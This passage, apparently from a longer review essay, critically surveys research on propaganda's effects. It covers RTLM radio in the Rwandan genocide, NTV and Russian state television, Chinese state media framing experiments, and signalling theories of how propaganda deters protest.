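In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station with close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared neighbouring villages whose reception differed because of the hills between them and the transmitters. Rwanda is very hilly, so this comparison is closer to random assignment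 than the German data allow.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for individual violence. Prosecutions were 62 to 69% higher in a village with full RTLM coverage than in one with none. Most villages had poor reception, so he attributes only about 10% of all participation, some 51,000 people, to the station. He attributes 29% of militia violence to it, and most of that came from villages near areas with good reception, whether or not they had good reception themselves. Reception of the milder government station, Radio Rwanda, had no detectable effect.

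Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts that reception at home is a good guide to who listened. Rural Africans often carried radios to the fields or gathered where the signal was good, and others heard the news by word of mouth. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of Rwandan households, while the signal maps imply that only about 20% of people had reception. Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps predict its number of prosecutions. Given two villages, the model correctly identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. He adds that perpetrators in interviews mostly describe recruitment in person.

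These objections reduce confidence in the 10% figure but don't overturn it. If people in villages with poor reception listened elsewhere, the comparison would usually understate the station's effect, unless the errors followed the pattern of violence. A station that caused a tenth of the violence might also add very little to a prediction of it. In-person recruitment fits Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that violence spread between villages, since a station could stir up a few militia leaders who then recruited everyone else.

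### Persuasion, terror and the news of who is in charge

Before the March 1933 election, the Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings, arrested Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties. This terror would distort the estimate of radio's effect only if it had more influence where reception was better, but that is quite possible because terror and good reception may both have been concentrated around cities. Adena and colleagues found that their results held after adjusting for local newspapers, cinemas and Hitler's speeches, but none of these measures violence.

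Because of the terror, the broadcasts may also have shown listeners who now held power, whether or not the speeches convinced them. Listeners heard Hitler speak as chancellor every few days while the police were arresting his opponents. Some of the extra votes and many of the new party memberships could therefore be acquiescence. RTLM likewise told Rwandans that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsi, and threatened those who refused to take part.

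Adena and colleagues argue that the backfire result rules out a pure signal of this kind. News that the state approves of denunciations should encourage them or have no effect, so if denunciations fell in some towns, people there must have been reacting to the content of the broadcasts. This is a good argument about those towns, provided the medieval data hold up. It is less helpful for the towns where denunciations rose, because people who already hated their Jewish neighbours may have needed only the state's permission. There is no comparable test for March 1933, so the argument can't settle what happened then. Russia's 1999 election, when an independent television channel still opposed the government, is a better case for studying persuasion without a terror campaign.

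## Russian television under independent and state control

Before the parliamentary election of December 1999, Russia's main state-controlled television channels campaigned for Unity, a party that Kremlin allies had created about three months earlier. NTV, a private channel and the only national one independent of the government, supported the opposition. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared the vote in places with and without NTV. In the version published in 2011, access to NTV lowered Unity's vote share by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. The effect on Unity was large, given that the party won about 23% of the vote nationally.

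NTV had inherited transmitters that the Soviet Union built for an educational channel, so its reach probably had little to do with the politics of 1999. The researchers also surveyed individual voters and found that NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after adjusting for how they had planned to vote a month before the election. The result therefore isn't simply due to opposition supporters choosing the channel. NTV had less influence on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more on retired people, who watched much more television.

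These effects are far larger than those of American campaign contact or the arrival of Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put NTV's persuasion rate at about 8%, below their figure for Fox, so Russian viewers do not seem to have been unusually easy to persuade. But far more people watched NTV, and Unity was so new that few voters can have had any loyalty to it. This last point fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages work better when people know little about a candidate.

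The study measures how much one dissenting channel, NTV, reduced support for the government, which also roughly indicates how much support the government could gain by silencing it. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001. The gain might well have been smaller by then, because voters had formed opinions about the new president, Vladimir Putin.

### Russian broadcasts in Ukraine

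In 2014 Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections soon after Russia annexed Crimea, while a Russian-backed separatist conflict was developing in the east. Because of the terrain, some Ukrainian towns near the border received Russian television, by then under state control, while neighbouring towns did not. Peisakhin and Rozenas's *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018) used this difference, together with precinct results and a survey, and found that Russian television substantially increased average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The survey suggests it did so by changing people's attitudes, not just by getting existing sympathisers to vote.

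The average combines different reactions. Voters in places that had supported pro-Russian candidates moved further towards them, while those with anti-Russian views either did not respond or moved away. Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern in German radio, but had to infer people's views partly from where medieval pogroms had occurred. Recent votes are a much better measure, so the Ukrainian study makes it more credible that propaganda can backfire among hostile audiences.

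The broadcasts gained votes for pro-Russian candidates overall because the border region already leaned towards Russia. In western Ukraine, the same programmes might have cost those candidates votes. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas emphasise that the broadcasts pushed both sides towards the extremes. A government with a sympathetic majority at home may accept this polarisation.

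### Advertising two films before the 2018 election

The closest Russian counterpart to the American campaign experiments took place during the March 2018 presidential election. Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023), in *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?*, randomly advertised two political films to voters. One was *The World Order 2018*, a 90-minute documentary in which Putin discusses world affairs. The state television presenter Vladimir Solovyov released it online ten days before the election. State channels advertised it but broadcast it only after the vote. The other was a 2017 film by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny about the hidden wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev. The authorities had barred Navalny from standing.

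Interviewers telephoned 1,533 people in six medium-sized cities two to four days before the vote. They asked people how they intended to vote, then assigned them to one of three equal groups. The first group heard a short description of the Putin film and was asked whether they had seen it. The second was asked the same kind of question about Navalny's film and told that it had been watched over 26 million times and had set off protests. Both groups then received a text message with a link to the film they had been asked about. The third group heard about neither film. More than 85% of the people asked about a film had not seen it. About a week after the election, the interviewers reached 862 people again and asked how they had voted.

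The Putin film had no overall effect on voting for Putin, but Navalny's film reduced it by 9 percentage points. Neither had a clear effect on turnout. These are intent-to-treat effects, averaged over everyone who was sent a link, including those who presumably ignored it.

A 9-point effect is surprisingly large for one question and a text message, given that the average American campaign contact has an effect of about a tenth of a point. Some of it may be a change in what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Rochlitz and colleagues adjust for voting intentions, which should remove a constant tendency to overstate support for Putin. But after a pollster asked them about a film on government corruption, people might have felt safer admitting to a vote against the president. The adjustment can't remove that change, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

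Even so, it makes sense that Navalny's film would do better. Russians had heard about Putin's role in the world for 18 years, while most of these voters had not seen the evidence about Medvedev's palaces. The film mainly affected people who were satisfied with the government, who presumably had the most to learn from it, and had no effect on the votes of people who were dissatisfied.

Rochlitz and colleagues also report that the Putin film increased votes for Putin among people who got their news only from traditional media, such as television and newspapers. They give the increase as 12% in one passage and 15% in another. Among people who also read news online, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. They conclude that state propaganda persuades its traditional audience but has difficulty reaching beyond it.

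This conclusion rests on only 212 people, about 70 per group, who were interviewed twice and relied entirely on traditional media. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a standard error of about 8 points, although adjusting for voting intentions makes the estimate more precise. Splitting the groups further by satisfaction with the government gives a 23% gain among dissatisfied users of traditional media and a 16% loss among dissatisfied users of online news. Both could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how many of the traditional-media group watched a film on YouTube, since their average age was about 58 and more than half were pensioners. They may have been responding to the interviewer's description, or to the film's advertising on state television.

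Other experiments support the finding that opposition messages can reduce a Russian incumbent's vote. For *Going Negative in Autocracy* (2024), Mironov and Petrachkova distributed about 130,000 copies of a newspaper criticising the incumbent before Moscow's 2013 mayoral election. They found that he lost votes to other candidates who addressed the same issues, and that the criticism did not reduce turnout.

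The results of promoting TV Rain, an independent online channel, were more mixed. Three weeks before the 2016 parliamentary election, researchers had the channel's paywall lifted in 15 randomly chosen cities and advertised it there (University of Bremen, *New working paper on the effect of independent media in an autocracy*). They also promoted it to randomly chosen individuals. Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* that among people who got news from social media, the channel made government supporters more likely to vote for the government and opponents less likely to do so. Among users of traditional media, it lowered support for the regime. So independent news can backfire, and it seems to reduce support for a government most among people who rarely encounter such news.

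### Telling supporters what they already think

Most Russians have approved of Putin since 2000. In *Rethinking Propaganda*, the political scientist Anton Shirikov (2022) argues that the main task of Putin's media is therefore to keep supporters, and that the easiest way to do this is to tell them what they already think. He rejects the assumption, common among scholars of authoritarian states, that citizens distrust official news. If they did, a government would have to trick them, for example by mixing truth with lies or putting politics into entertainment, or else give up on persuasion and use propaganda to intimidate.

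In this theory of belief affirmation, state media repeat views that government supporters already hold, such as that the West humiliated Russia after the Soviet collapse. Supporters conclude that these outlets are on their side and therefore trustworthy. Independent outlets often carry unwelcome news, so supporters come to see them as unreliable. The government can then use supporters' trust in state media to persuade them of something new. In 2022, for example, state television presented the invasion of Ukraine as another war against Nazis and a hostile West.

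The theory also implies that honest coverage of a government's failures would lose trust among its supporters, though it might win some among critics. In Shirikov's formal model, these two groups start with different beliefs. If those beliefs are far enough apart, no single style of coverage can seem accurate to both groups.

To test this, Shirikov advertised an online quiz on Facebook in 2020 that asked Russians to tell true headlines from false ones. The main analysis covers 15,637 people and 266,885 answers. Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe headlines that flattered Russia or attacked the West and Ukraine, and 18 points less likely to believe critical ones.

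| Headline | Accuracy | Supporters who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| California has banned the words "husband" and "wife" | False | 73% |
| Pope Francis has given Putin a rare medal for peace | False | 23% |
| Putin has given himself lifelong immunity from prosecution | True | 16% |
| Ukraine's economy has been growing faster than Russia's | True | 14% |

Supporters mostly rejected the story about the medal, even though it flattered Putin. Shirikov thinks this is because, unlike the story about California, it had no connection to their deeply held beliefs. Russians weren't indifferent to the truth either. In a later memo, Shirikov (2024) reports that respondents believed true headlines 55% of the time and false ones 33%.

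The quiz also randomly attributed each headline to a state outlet or an independent one. A state label made stories 2 to 3 points more believable to Putin's supporters, the opposite of what we would expect if everyone distrusted state media. A nationally representative survey of 1,608 people showed an effect in the same direction. When the headline was critical of Russia, strong supporters no longer trusted the state outlet more than the independent one. This fits the prediction that honest reporting hurts state outlets, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap. *Propaganda That Sells*, the study published in The Journal of Politics, expanded the experiment to over 22,000 participants and reached the same conclusions.

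Many of Putin's supporters trust state television even though they know it isn't independent. In another survey of about 2,100 people, 58% of his supporters said that the leading state channel, Channel One, was not independent of the authorities. Of those, 89% still thought its coverage was mostly accurate. Almost 60% of supporters knew of at least one independent outlet, which they could easily have found online at the time, but very few trusted any. *How Propaganda Works* (Shirikov, 2022) finds a similar pattern across countries. On average, people trust the media more in non-democracies, and trust is more strongly linked to support for the ruling party there, although some respondents may be afraid to express distrust.

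This is good evidence against the older view that citizens of autocracies generally distrust state media, though that view is accurate about a minority, Putin's critics. The evidence that affirming people's beliefs keeps them loyal is much weaker. The gaps between supporters and critics show that people believe what suits them, which is also true in democracies, and the label experiment measures trust in a headline rather than support for Putin.

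Shirikov also argues that propaganda is very unlikely to have created Putin's majority, because the state had relatively weak control of the media in his first years. The NTV study is evidence against this, since it found that access to a single independent channel substantially reduced the vote for the Kremlin's new party in 1999. State television therefore probably helped to build the support that it later maintained. Persuasion may matter most while people are still forming a view of a leader, and affirmation may matter most after they have formed one.

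If this is right, a regime with a loyal majority has little need for cleverer arguments, and its supporters' beliefs limit what it can ask of them. Shirikov notes that the Russian government struggled to get people to accept its COVID restrictions and to hide economic problems.

### Four weeks of close attention to the news

In autumn 2023, Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev tested whether Russians would become more critical of state television if they examined it carefully. They describe the design in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Telling Russians to distrust official news during the war in Ukraine would have looked like political interference, so the researchers presented the study as exercises in analysing television. Participants counted, for example, how often a news segment portrayed Russia or other countries positively or negatively.

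The analysis covers 1,176 people, who did the exercises over four weeks. A control group watched only Kultura, a channel about the arts. A second group watched Kultura and the main state channel, Rossiya-1, while a third compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a private channel with more balanced news. Two weeks after the last exercise, the researchers asked participants about their media habits and political views.

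*Still Watching, Less Persuaded* reports that both groups that had analysed Rossiya-1 supported the regime less than the control group did, but trusted state media as much as before. The memo calls the political differences "not dramatic but tangible" and says that these participants were also more worried about the war. They could see that Rossiya-1 favoured the government, but this did not seem to bother them. Of these participants, 77 to 78% said they watched the channel for news, compared with 72% of the control group, though the later paper treats exposure to state media as unchanged.

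Analysing state television alone may reduce support for the state because people who pay closer attention notice more bad news, including in programmes they already watch. An earlier version of the study, *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble*, found that participants became better informed about current events. Participants may also have started using other sources. By the end, 23% of the group that had analysed RTVI used it for news, compared with 9% of the other participants.

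The exercises' effects on political views appeared mainly among people who were already sceptical. Putin's supporters, the loyal majority on whom the regime depends, recognised the bias of Rossiya-1 as well as his critics did, but they changed neither their viewing habits nor their opinions. Critics might simply have become more willing to express views they already held, a real possibility in a survey about an ongoing war.

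## Chinese state media and the attitudes it moves

If a regime's supporters trust state media because the coverage matches their beliefs, as Shirikov argues about Russia, they should be hard to persuade when the regime suddenly changes its policy. Pan, Shao and Xu (2021), in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, tested this in China, where the Communist Party has substantially changed its position on several issues. They found that a two-minute news item could move viewers towards either of two opposing policies. In other experiments, Chinese state media increased anger at foreign countries and, less consistently, improved opinions of the government.

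### Opposing policies on the same news programme

Pan and colleagues worked with Chinese media professionals to make six news items in the style of *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state television bulletin that 55 to 60 million people watch every evening. Three items were about reforming state-owned companies, and three were about China's dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea. On each issue, two items presented opposing policies that the government had held at different times, and the third gave only background facts. For example, one item on state companies argued that market competition would make them more efficient, while another argued that they serve the public and that the state should lead their reform. The same academic appeared in all three items on an issue, so differences between speakers can't explain the results. The researchers recruited 830 people from 26 provinces and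 showed each person one randomly chosen item per issue.

The table compares each item's effect with that of the background facts. The middle column uses a direct question with three possible answers, and the last column combines nine questions on related policies.

| News item | Direct question (1 to 3 scale) | Related views (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Market-led reform | 0.3 towards the market | 0.3 towards the market |
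| State-led reform | 0.3 towards the state | 0.2 towards the state |
| Cooperation with the Philippines | 0.15 towards cooperation | 0.19 towards cooperation |
| Defending China's territory | 0.3 towards a hard line | 0.26 towards a hard line |

Viewers' earlier opinions made little difference to how they responded. Supporters of free markets moved towards state control after watching the item that favoured it, and nationalists became more willing to cooperate with the Philippines. Russian television in Ukraine, by contrast, left hostile viewers unmoved or pushed them further away.

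Pan and colleagues attribute their result to framing, which changes the aspect of an issue that people think about. In the model they use, an attitude is the sum of a person's judgements of a policy's features (v), each multiplied by how prominent that feature is in the person's mind (w):

attitude = w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + …

Suppose someone rates market-led reform at +2 for efficiency and −1 for public welfare. If both features have a weight of 0.5, the overall attitude is +0.5. A broadcast about welfare might raise the weight on welfare to 0.8 and lower the weight on efficiency to 0.2. The overall attitude then falls to −0.4, although the person still thinks markets are efficient. Shifting the weights this way is easiest for a broadcaster with no rivals, because nobody else on the air will bring up efficiency. By contrast, Ukrainians who received Russian television could also hear their own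 country's media.

Two days later, the researchers reached 353 of the 556 people they tried to contact again. On both issues, people who had watched opposing items still held different views. But the items had no detectable effect on patriotism, trust in the central or local government, or political behaviour such as making complaints.

Viewers may also have adopted whatever they took to be the government's current policy. About 86% thought the items came from the state broadcaster, and 94% and 96% said the policies on the two issues were correct, even though different groups had watched items in favour of opposite policies. Pan and colleagues doubt that people were just giving safe answers, because the questions were not politically sensitive and the survey was online. Still, a person can sincerely agree with a policy because the government has chosen it, and this experiment can't distinguish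 that from being convinced by the argument.

### Anger at foreign countries

In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed real propaganda videos to over 6,800 people in China. The videos came from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts, and each already had hundreds of thousands or millions of views. Most were soft propaganda, and they focused on foreign violations of China's sovereignty.

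The videos made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. A signature is better evidence than an answer on a scale, although it is easy to sign a petition that the state would approve of.

Mattingly and Yao found no effect on opinions of the government's performance or on people's stated willingness to protest against the state. The first result is not very surprising, since a drama about a foreign invasion contains little information about how well the government runs the country today. As for the second, many people suspect governments of stirring up nationalism to distract citizens from problems at home, and if that worked quickly, willingness to protest should have fallen. However, few people in China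 may be prepared to tell a survey that they would protest, in which case the number could not have fallen much.

A government can use anger at foreigners to build support for a confrontation, but that anger may then make compromise harder. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the item favouring a hard line had a somewhat larger effect than the one favouring cooperation, though the difference could be due to chance.

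### The end of zero-COVID

For most of the pandemic, Chinese state media praised the "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and quarantines. Protests spread in November 2022, and in early December the government dropped nearly all the restrictions. State media then began to play down the danger of the virus. In *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) surveyed 3,314 people that month to see how they reacted to the reversal.

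The experiment used real excerpts from Xinhua, the state news agency. One group read soft propaganda for reopening, in which medical experts compared the Omicron variant to seasonal flu. A second group read hard propaganda for reopening, made up of commands and slogans. Two more groups each read one of these texts, but first read a November text in the same style that defended zero-COVID. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

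None of the messages improved people's ratings of the government's response to COVID. The contradictory soft messages lowered those ratings by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Yang and Zhu had predicted this, which makes a moderately significant result (p = 0.027) more believable. But the estimates for the other three groups were also negative, so part of the drop may have come from reminding people of the pandemic rather than from the contradiction.

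The messages did change opinions about policy. Among people who read only a message for reopening, the soft version raised support for reopening by 0.25 points and the hard version by 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If slogans work about as well as medical evidence, the evidence probably isn't what persuades people. Yang and Zhu think the change in the official position mattered more than the style of the message, and that some people may have wanted to reopen all along but only now felt comfortable saying so.

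### People who would rather read something else

Many Chinese citizens avoid official news when they can. Xiaoxiao Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, found that these citizens are easier to persuade than those who don't avoid it.

Shen ran six online experiments between 2019 and 2021 with about 800 people each, some 80% of them aged 30 or under. One group had to read a propaganda article, another had to read a neutral article, and a third could choose between the two. Let α be the share of the third group who chose propaganda. Random assignment means that all three groups contain about the same share of such people. The choice group and the neutral group therefore differ only in what these "choosers" read, so the difference in average support for the regime is α times the effect on choosers. Similar reasoning gives the effect on "avoiders":

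effect on choosers = (choice group − neutral group) / α

effect on avoiders = (propaganda group − choice group) / (1 − α)

Across the six surveys, having to read propaganda raised support for the regime by 0.171 points on an eight-question index. The effect was 0.460 points among avoiders and close to zero (−0.054) among choosers. These figures imply that about 56% of people chose propaganda. Shen describes the effect on avoiders as an increase of about 46%, but points on the index are not percentages.

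Shen suggests that avoiders justified the unwelcome task to themselves, since reading propaganda increased how important and understandable they found the issue more than it did for choosers. A simpler explanation is that choosers were already familiar with what the propaganda said, as they tended to be older men who were very interested in politics and followed the news more often.

The method assumes that having a choice does not affect people's answers. If having a choice made them slightly less inclined to praise the government, the calculation would overstate the effect on avoiders and understate the effect on choosers. Shen also measured attitudes right after people finished reading, so the effect could have disappeared within days.

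Even if the effect on avoiders is real, a government benefits only if it can reach them. It can require some people to pay attention. Employees of Chinese public institutions, for example, have to study propaganda as part of their jobs. To attract everyone else, state outlets have made their social media posts more entertaining. *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, has over 153 million followers on Weibo. It has posted a film tie-in about China's nuclear industry and pictures of a frost-covered pine alongside posts urging people to study President Xi's words.

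*The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) examined more than seven million Weibo posts from 96 state media and government accounts between 2009 and 2023, and found a sharp rise in soft propaganda. It also reported two experiments with about 8,700 people. When participants had to read the posts, the softer style made almost no difference. When they could leave for another outlet, it had a negative effect, because people who would otherwise have chosen serious news lost interest. Softer posts did not attract a larger audience overall, improve political knowledge or make people feel warmer towards the government.

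This seems to conflict with Mattingly and Yao's results because the two teams tested different kinds of soft propaganda. Mattingly and Yao selected popular, emotional videos on a single theme and made sure people saw them. Zhang and Liu studied what happens when official accounts adopt the tone of entertainment more generally. A rousing drama can stir nationalism, while chatty posts may make a newspaper less useful to people who want news. Zhang and Liu's finding is probably the better guide to what most state outlets can gain from a livelier style, because their participants were free to leave.

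### Messages people have already heard

*Framing Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026) directly addresses saturation, in which earlier propaganda leaves a new message with little to add. In early 2026, Shen and Huang showed almost 3,000 Chinese internet users short texts adapted from *People's Daily* that justified Chinese aid by its economic benefits, its political advantages or China's humanitarian responsibility. In their first analysis, they found no average effect on support for aid. They attributed this to years of earlier exposure to such messages. They argued that a ceiling effect was unlikely because support averaged about 7.2 out of 10, which left room for it to rise.

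Two months later, *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* replaced that result with a revised analysis of the same experiment. The strongest messages, which emphasised economic benefits, competition with other powers or praise from foreigners, raised support for aid by about 0.1 standard deviations. The humanitarian message had a weaker effect. The revision combined two control groups and adjusted for respondents' earlier support for aid, which made the estimates more precise but left them similar in size. The two versions' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, and the effect is probably real but small.

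Shen and Huang still argue for saturation, because the messages worked best on people who said they had never come across news about foreign aid, with an effect of about 0.2 SD. But that group made up at most 2% of the sample, or around 60 people, so the evidence is weak. People who saw more news about aid also supported it more before the experiment. Past propaganda could have persuaded them, or people who like foreign aid might pay more attention to news about it.

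The idea is still plausible, and it would also explain why Shen's choosers did not respond. If it is right, experiments on familiar subjects understate how much state media have shaped attitudes over the years.

Saturation also implies that propaganda should have larger effects on people who have heard little of it, such as foreigners and the young. Mattingly and colleagues (2024) tested Chinese state messages on people in 19 countries and found that the messages persuaded people that China's model was superior to America's. They had no reason to fear the Chinese government, so fear can't explain their answers. Most had presumably seen much less Chinese propaganda than people in China, but they also lacked the everyday experience of Chinese government that might have led them to doubt the messages.

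The best evidence on young people comes from *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), in which the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new politics curriculum that reached Chinese provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. They surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the new textbooks with those who had just missed them. The new curriculum gave students a more favourable view of how China is governed and made them more sceptical of free markets, but the evidence on their behaviour was mixed. The students had already left school when surveyed, so the effects had outlasted the course. Students at an elite university are not typical, but one might expect them to be harder to indoctrinate than most.

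Mattingly and Yao cite the same study as evidence that party propaganda does not effectively strengthen nationalism. The textbooks therefore had almost the reverse effect of the videos, which increased hostility to foreigners but did not change opinions of the government. People seem to change their minds mostly about the subject of the message.

### Agreement with policies and support for the regime

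Agreement with particular policies is the most consistent effect in these experiments. It is useful to a government even if nobody comes to like the government more, because a regime that can win agreement to whatever it decides, and then to the opposite, needs loyalty less. This probably works best on subjects that people know mainly from the news, such as foreign aid or the South China Sea. Everyone in China had lived through the COVID restrictions, and on that subject state media could win support for the new policy but did not improve the government's reputation for its handling of the pandemic.

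The evidence on support for the regime itself is divided. Shen found an increase, but only immediately after reading, while Pan and colleagues found no change in trust. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, presented at the Midwest Political Science Association in April 2026, reanalyzes many experiments and concludes that propaganda improves ratings of a regime's performance about equally well across a wide range of audiences. The two-sentence conference summary gives no effect sizes and does not identify the experiments, so this conclusion deserves little weight.

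Studies also disagree about which citizens respond. *The consequences of political persuasion in Greater China*, a dissertation on schooling and the media, finds that persuasion works better on people whose families benefit from state patronage and who already lean towards the regime. For others it often has little effect and sometimes backfires. This is difficult to reconcile with the large effect Shen found on people who avoid official news, unless many of them do so because politics bores them rather than because they oppose the government.

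In the surveys inside China, as in the Russian film experiment, a message may change what people are willing to say without changing what they think. Shen and Huang acknowledge that they did not use indirect questions, which could reveal hidden opposition to foreign aid. Some of the support they measured could therefore be acquiescence.

Yang and Zhu found a clearer sign of acquiescence when they asked people how likely they would be to join a protest against a seven-day local lockdown. Reading hard propaganda for zero-COVID and then hard propaganda against it lowered willingness to protest by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, without improving opinions of the government. Yang and Zhu suggest people saw the contradiction as a display of power, since only a dominant regime can reverse itself so bluntly. Reading only hard propaganda for reopening did not reduce willingness to protest, and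 it made people more likely to think the state would consider a protest against local restrictions legitimate.

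## Propaganda that displays strength in China, Turkey and Venezuela

Yang and Zhu found that contradictory slogans can deter protest, which is hard to explain by persuasion alone. According to the signalling theory of propaganda, a government can gain from messages that few people believe, because only a strong government has the resources to fill public life with them. Citizens see the messages everywhere, conclude that the government is strong and stay quiet.

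### Why publish what nobody believes

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen developed an early version of this idea by studying Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. In *Acting "As If"* she repeats a story about an officer who ordered soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. One said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light the sky with his face. Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, argues that Syrians acted "as if" they revered Asad and that the regime did not need anyone to believe such things. More absurd performances showed more clearly that the regime could make most people obey.

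The performances also isolated people, since each person saw others obeying and could not tell who else disbelieved. Jokes partly reduced this isolation, because laughter showed people that others disbelieved too, but those who laughed still complied. The cult spread to ordinary Syrians only after the regime had defeated the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982 and survived an attempted takeover by Asad's brother in 1984, so people had good reason to take the display of power seriously.

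Haifeng Huang, a political scientist who studies China, has applied the theory to ordinary state media. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), he points out that many Chinese people dislike and ridicule the state news program *Xinwen Lianbo*, but that the state still demonstrates its power by broadcasting it to the whole country at seven every evening.

To see why the cost matters, suppose a government gains 6 units from looking strong. Flooding the country with slogans costs a strong government 2, because it already has obedient officials, schools and broadcasters. It would cost a weak government 10, because it would have to bribe or coerce them. Only strong governments benefit on balance, so only they do it, and citizens can infer strength from the slogans, whatever their content. If the weak government's cost fell below 6, it would publish slogans too, and citizens could no longer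 infer strength from them.

### How a protest fails when everyone wants it

Citizens who think the government is strong may stay at home even if they all want it gone. Imagine a town where 10,000 people want to remove the governor. If at least 2,000 march, they succeed, which is worth 10 to each person who took part. If fewer march, the police arrest them, which costs each of them 5. Anyone who stays at home gets 0. Let p be the chance, in a person's own estimate, that enough others will come. Marching is then worth

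10 × p − 5 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above one third. If everyone puts p at 0.5, marching is worth 2.5, so everyone marches and the protest succeeds. If everyone puts p at 0.2, marching is worth −2. Everyone stays at home, and the protest fails although nobody's opinion of the governor has changed.

Propaganda could stop this march by lowering p, either by making the governor look popular or by making other people look frightened. It could also convince people that the punishment would be worse. If they put the harm of arrest at 20 instead of 5, they would march only if p were above two thirds, and even the optimists at 0.5 would stay at home. Most of the tests below can't separate these two effects, which matters because AI could affect each differently.

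### Students and internet users in China

Huang's first test was a survey of students who had to take political education courses at a Chinese university, according to the Abandoned Footnotes blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), which shares its title with one of his articles. Only 8% said they studied even somewhat actively for these courses. Huang assumed that students who remembered more of the material did so mostly because they wanted good marks, and he compared students with similar academic standing. Those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but less willing to take part in dissent. He concluded that the courses had taught them that the government was strong, even if they didn't think it was good.

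The blog's author agrees with the theory but suggests that better students may simply judge the government's power more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF", apparently Huang, replies that the adjustment for academic standing deals with differences in ability. The adjustment helps, but students who dutifully learn what the authorities assign may also be more inclined to avoid trouble.

His 2018 study avoids this problem through random assignment. In April 2016, 598 Chinese internet users saw either no propaganda or one of three real examples that Huang considered crude. They then answered questions about China and its government, and said how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest. The table shows each message's effect compared with no propaganda, with standard errors in brackets. The opinion index adds up the answers to five questions, each scored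 from 0 to 1.

| Message | Opinion of country and government | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and photograph glorifying Xi | −0.31 (0.09) | −0.07 (0.03) |
| Editorial attacking a tycoon who had criticised Xi | −0.20 (0.09) | −0.08 (0.03) |
| Report that 95% of overseas viewers liked a state television gala | −0.05 (0.09) | −0.06 (0.03) |
| All three combined | −0.19 (0.08) | −0.07 (0.03) |

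Hard propaganda worsened people's opinions, but it also made them less willing to protest and more interested in moving abroad. Opinions did not improve in any of the subgroups Huang examined, including people who believed that China needs a strong government. He calls this the "pathology" of hard propaganda, because it deters dissent now but leaves the government with less goodwill if its power falters. The evidence for deterrence is decent but not overwhelming. The combined effect on protest is about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and two of the three individual estimates are significant only at the 10% level.

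People who have just read a menacing editorial may also become more careful about what they say in a survey. Yang and Zhu reply that a regime can remain stable if it makes people lie in public, whatever they think privately. This is a fair point about acquiescence, but someone who hides a plan to protest when surveyed may still go to the protest.

In a 2018 experiment with 895 Chinese internet users, researchers tested how propaganda affects people's expectations of others. They showed some participants a state media item, such as a video about China's achievements or an article calling China the world's largest democracy. Participants gave their own views and then guessed how an average person who had seen the same item would answer. The items raised participants' own support for the regime by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, adjusted for their background and earlier attitudes, but raised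 the support they attributed to the average person by 9.2 points. Participants also thought the average person would be less willing to protest.

However, their own willingness to protest did not change. The researchers explain this with a statistical model in which low expectations of others make people less willing to protest, while some of the items make them more willing in other ways, and the two effects cancel out. The model assumes that nothing else links people's expectations of others to their own willingness, which is doubtful because timid people may assume that others are timid too. So there is good evidence that propaganda lowers p, but much weaker evidence that lowering p keeps people from protesting.

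The participants also may not have been overestimating propaganda's influence. Without propaganda, they thought the average person supported the regime less than they said they supported it themselves, and the propaganda items narrowed this gap. Perhaps people express their own doubts by attributing them to "the average person", and propaganda makes them more careful about expressing doubts even indirectly.

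### Eight million newspaper articles

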